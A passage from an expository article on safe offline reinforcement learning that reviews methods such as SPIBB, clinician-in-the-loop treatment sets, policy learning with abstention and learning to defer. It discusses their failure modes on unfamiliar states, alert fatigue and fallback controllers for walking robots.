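$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. One of Laroche and colleagues' test environments is a grid of 25 cells with four actions and $\gamma=0.95$. With $V_{\max}=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 8 million examples of each action in each cell. In practice researchers use much lower thresholds. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) chose 10 as the best compromise in its experiments.

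The support for low thresholds therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated their small tests 100,000 times with new datasets and examined the worst 1 per cent of results as well as the average. They report that SPIBB did better than earlier methods on both measures.

Copying the baseline is only as cautious as the baseline. An old walking controller may have no good response to a posture that never occurred during recording. Exact counts are almost useless for continuous states, so a neural-network version of SPIBB uses pseudo-counts, which estimate how often similar states occurred. Pseudo-counts are in effect another detector of unfamiliar states and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

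### Several acceptable treatments

Instead of deciding when to involve a clinician, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, leave every decision to one. Their policy returns a set of treatments with nearly equal estimated value, and the clinician chooses among them using information that the reward omits, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. The set must satisfy

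$$V^\pi(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value. With $\zeta=0.05$, a clinician who always picked the worst treatment in the set would lose at most 5 per cent.

The algorithm limits the total loss by assuming, when it values each treatment, that the worst allowed choices will follow. Checking each treatment separately would let small losses add up. Suppose a patient is treated for ten steps, the best choice adds 0.05 at each step, and survival adds 1 at the end, for a best total of 1.5. Giving up 0.05 at any one step lowers the remaining value by less than 5 per cent, so a separate check with a 5 per cent limit would allow it every time. A clinician who gave it up at all ten steps would end with 1.0, a third less than the best total. Tang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's method works when rewards are never negative and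 no state can recur.

They applied the method to sepsis, using a setup based on the AI Clinician's, and report that it found clinically meaningful alternatives. The clinician can also reject implausible advice, but only if she recognises it.

However, the size of the set reflects how close the doses are in estimated value and doesn't measure how much data supports those estimates. In a group with few patients, a chance difference in survival could leave only one dose in the set, which would look like firm advice.

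### Abstaining when good policies disagree

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, tie abstention more directly to what the data leaves uncertain. Their policies choose between two treatments or abstain. Abstaining scores the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus $p$. If the survival rates are 60 and 52 per cent and $p$ is 5 points, abstaining scores 61, which is higher than either treatment. If the rates are 60 and 40 per cent, abstaining scores only 55, so the policy should choose the better treatment.

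The method doesn't need to estimate these rates for each patient. It uses half the data to find the best rule in a permitted class, such as small decision trees, and the other rules that did almost as well. Wherever one of these gives a different answer from the best rule, the policy may abstain. The method then uses the other half of the data to choose among the resulting policies.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best rule shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. A hundred times as many patients would reduce the limit on the shortfall about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Part of the improvement comes from counting the abstention bonus as reward.

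Rules can still agree about a patient when the log has no similar patients. Suppose every permitted rule treats all patients above a cut-off age, the log covers ages 20 to 70, and the best cut-offs are near 50. All the good rules will treat a 95-year-old, so the policy won't abstain.

The theory excludes such cases by assuming that every kind of patient has a probability of at least $\kappa$ of receiving each treatment. The bound grows with $1/\kappa^2$, so it is 2,500 times as large when $\kappa$ is 1 per cent as when it is 50 per cent. Sawarni and colleagues also prove that the bonus protects against a limited change in how well the treatments work, but this result does not cover new kinds of patients.

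The researchers make the policy usable by replacing each abstention with the baseline treatment, then test the result on held-out data. The system adopts the new policy only if a statistical test shows an improvement; otherwise it keeps the baseline. In over 2,000 synthetic trials, it adopted a worse policy at most 5 per cent of the time. With at least 1,000 patients, it also found improvements more often than the comparison methods, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better.

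### The value of deferring is also an estimate

A policy that defers when deferring has the highest estimated value can make the same extrapolation errors as any other policy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show what an ideal rule would do for a system that labels inputs such as X-ray images. It would defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\ \le\ P(M=Y\mid x)$$

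The left side is the probability that the best label $y$ is correct for input $x$, and the right side is the probability that the expert's answer $M$ is correct. The system defers if, for example, the first is 70 per cent and the second is 80 per cent. In practice, Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra label and train a network on examples from a single distribution. Training doesn't ensure that either probability is right for inputs far from that distribution.

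The earlier example with one state variable shows how adding deferral can fail. Action A had a fitted value of $5+2s$, and the data covered values of $s$ from 0 to 1. Suppose the designers add deferral, with a fitted value of 6 everywhere. The policy then defers below $s=0.5$ and picks A above it. At $s=3$, A's fitted value is inflated to 11, so the policy again takes the disastrous action, even if 6 is exactly right for deferring there.

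Deferral has one advantage over other actions when experts produced the log. Every row is then an example of letting the expert decide, so estimating the value of deferring doesn't require guessing about unrecorded actions, at least in recorded states. But the policy must compare that value with the value of acting, and in an unfamiliar state both values are extrapolations.

The drift towards constant outputs that Kang and colleagues found could help if deferral had the best average reward. In the antibiotic test data, with $\omega=0.92$, the doctors' choices had an average reward of about 0.864. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin, one of the first-line drugs, would have averaged 0.899. A network whose outputs had drifted to these averages would defer if the bonus for deferring were above 0.035, and would prescribe nitrofurantoin to every unfamiliar patient if it were smaller. Boominathan and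 colleagues used a linear model, which needn't drift this way.

A separate trigger avoids comparing the two values. The system could defer whenever a detector raises an alarm or a count falls below a threshold, even if the policy's action has a very high Q-value. The drawback is unnecessary handovers. If only one alarm in six is correct, as in the earlier example of a rare fault, deferring is worthwhile only when a correct alarm prevents more than about six times the harm or expense of a handover.

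None of the main tests described here withheld a group of states from both the policy and the deferral rule and then counted deferrals. SLTD's tests come closest, but their deferral rule had data from the new conditions. Withholding that data would show whether the system defers because it lacks data or only because it has learned that the expert does better.

### Experts who are wrong, busy or slow

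Deferring to an expert in an unfamiliar state helps only if the expert does better there than the policy would. In the antibiotic study, the doctors' prescriptions were ineffective for 11.9 per cent of test patients. A patient unlike those in the policy's training data may also be unfamiliar to the doctor.

The best reason to expect deferral to help is that the expert may have more information than the policy, such as what a doctor sees at the bedside. Mozannar and Sontag explicitly allow for this.

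An expert who makes predictable errors can also be useful. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather model that always forecasts too high a temperature. Their method learns a correction for each expert and decides when an answer is worth its fee. It adds an uncertainty bonus that favours asking, because a poor early correction could otherwise make a valuable expert look useless. They prove that total excess cost over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt T\log T$, and report lower costs than seven methods that used experts' answers uncorrected.

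This approach requires the true outcome after every round, even when the system didn't ask an expert, and it assumes that asking doesn't change the outcome. Both conditions are more likely to hold in weather forecasting than in medical treatment. A correction learned from familiar cases may also fail in an unfamiliar one, where the expert could make a different kind of mistake.

Frequent requests also risk causing alert fatigue. Boominathan and colleagues warn that doctors who receive too many computerised alerts stop paying attention to them. The diabetes simulator used 15-minute steps, so a deferral rate of 40 per cent means about 38 requests per patient per day. A clinician responsible for ten such patients would receive a request about every four minutes, day and night.

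Penalizing the system for each request reduces the workload, but SLTD's penalty is the same in every state. The penalty can suppress a rare request about an unfamiliar patient as easily as a routine one. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty in critical care than in the treatment of chronic illness. A designer could also waive the penalty when a separate detector raises an alarm.

A delay in a person's response matters little for HIV treatment, where the records grouped decisions into intervals of four to six months. But if a person needs one second to respond, a walking robot that makes 50 decisions a second must make another 50 in the meantime, so deferring to a person also requires an automatic fallback. Deferring early, as SLTD does, could give the person time to respond, but the dynamics model would have to predict the problem.

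### When stopping is dangerous

MOReL's HALT state has no safe equivalent on a walking robot, which falls if its motors stop mid-stride. The robot needs a fallback that works from its current posture.

Triggering the fallback earlier makes each attempt safer but attempts more frequent. Suppose the fallback is a controlled descent that fails 1 per cent of the time from a lean of 5 degrees and 40 per cent of the time from 15 degrees. If the robot reaches 5 degrees 100 times a day but 15 degrees only twice, an early trigger causes about one fall a day and a late trigger causes 0.8. The early trigger is no safer overall, and it interrupts the robot's work 50 times as often.

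A milder first response could improve this trade-off. At 5 degrees, the robot could shorten its steps, then begin the descent only if the lean kept growing. This helps only if slow walking is reliable from a 5-degree lean, which a log of fast walking can't show.

The fallback is therefore another controller with its own limits, which engineers have to find. They can push the robot into many postures above a padded floor and record which descents succeed. This is much easier than testing the learned policy in every posture it might reach, because a descent controller has one simple goal.
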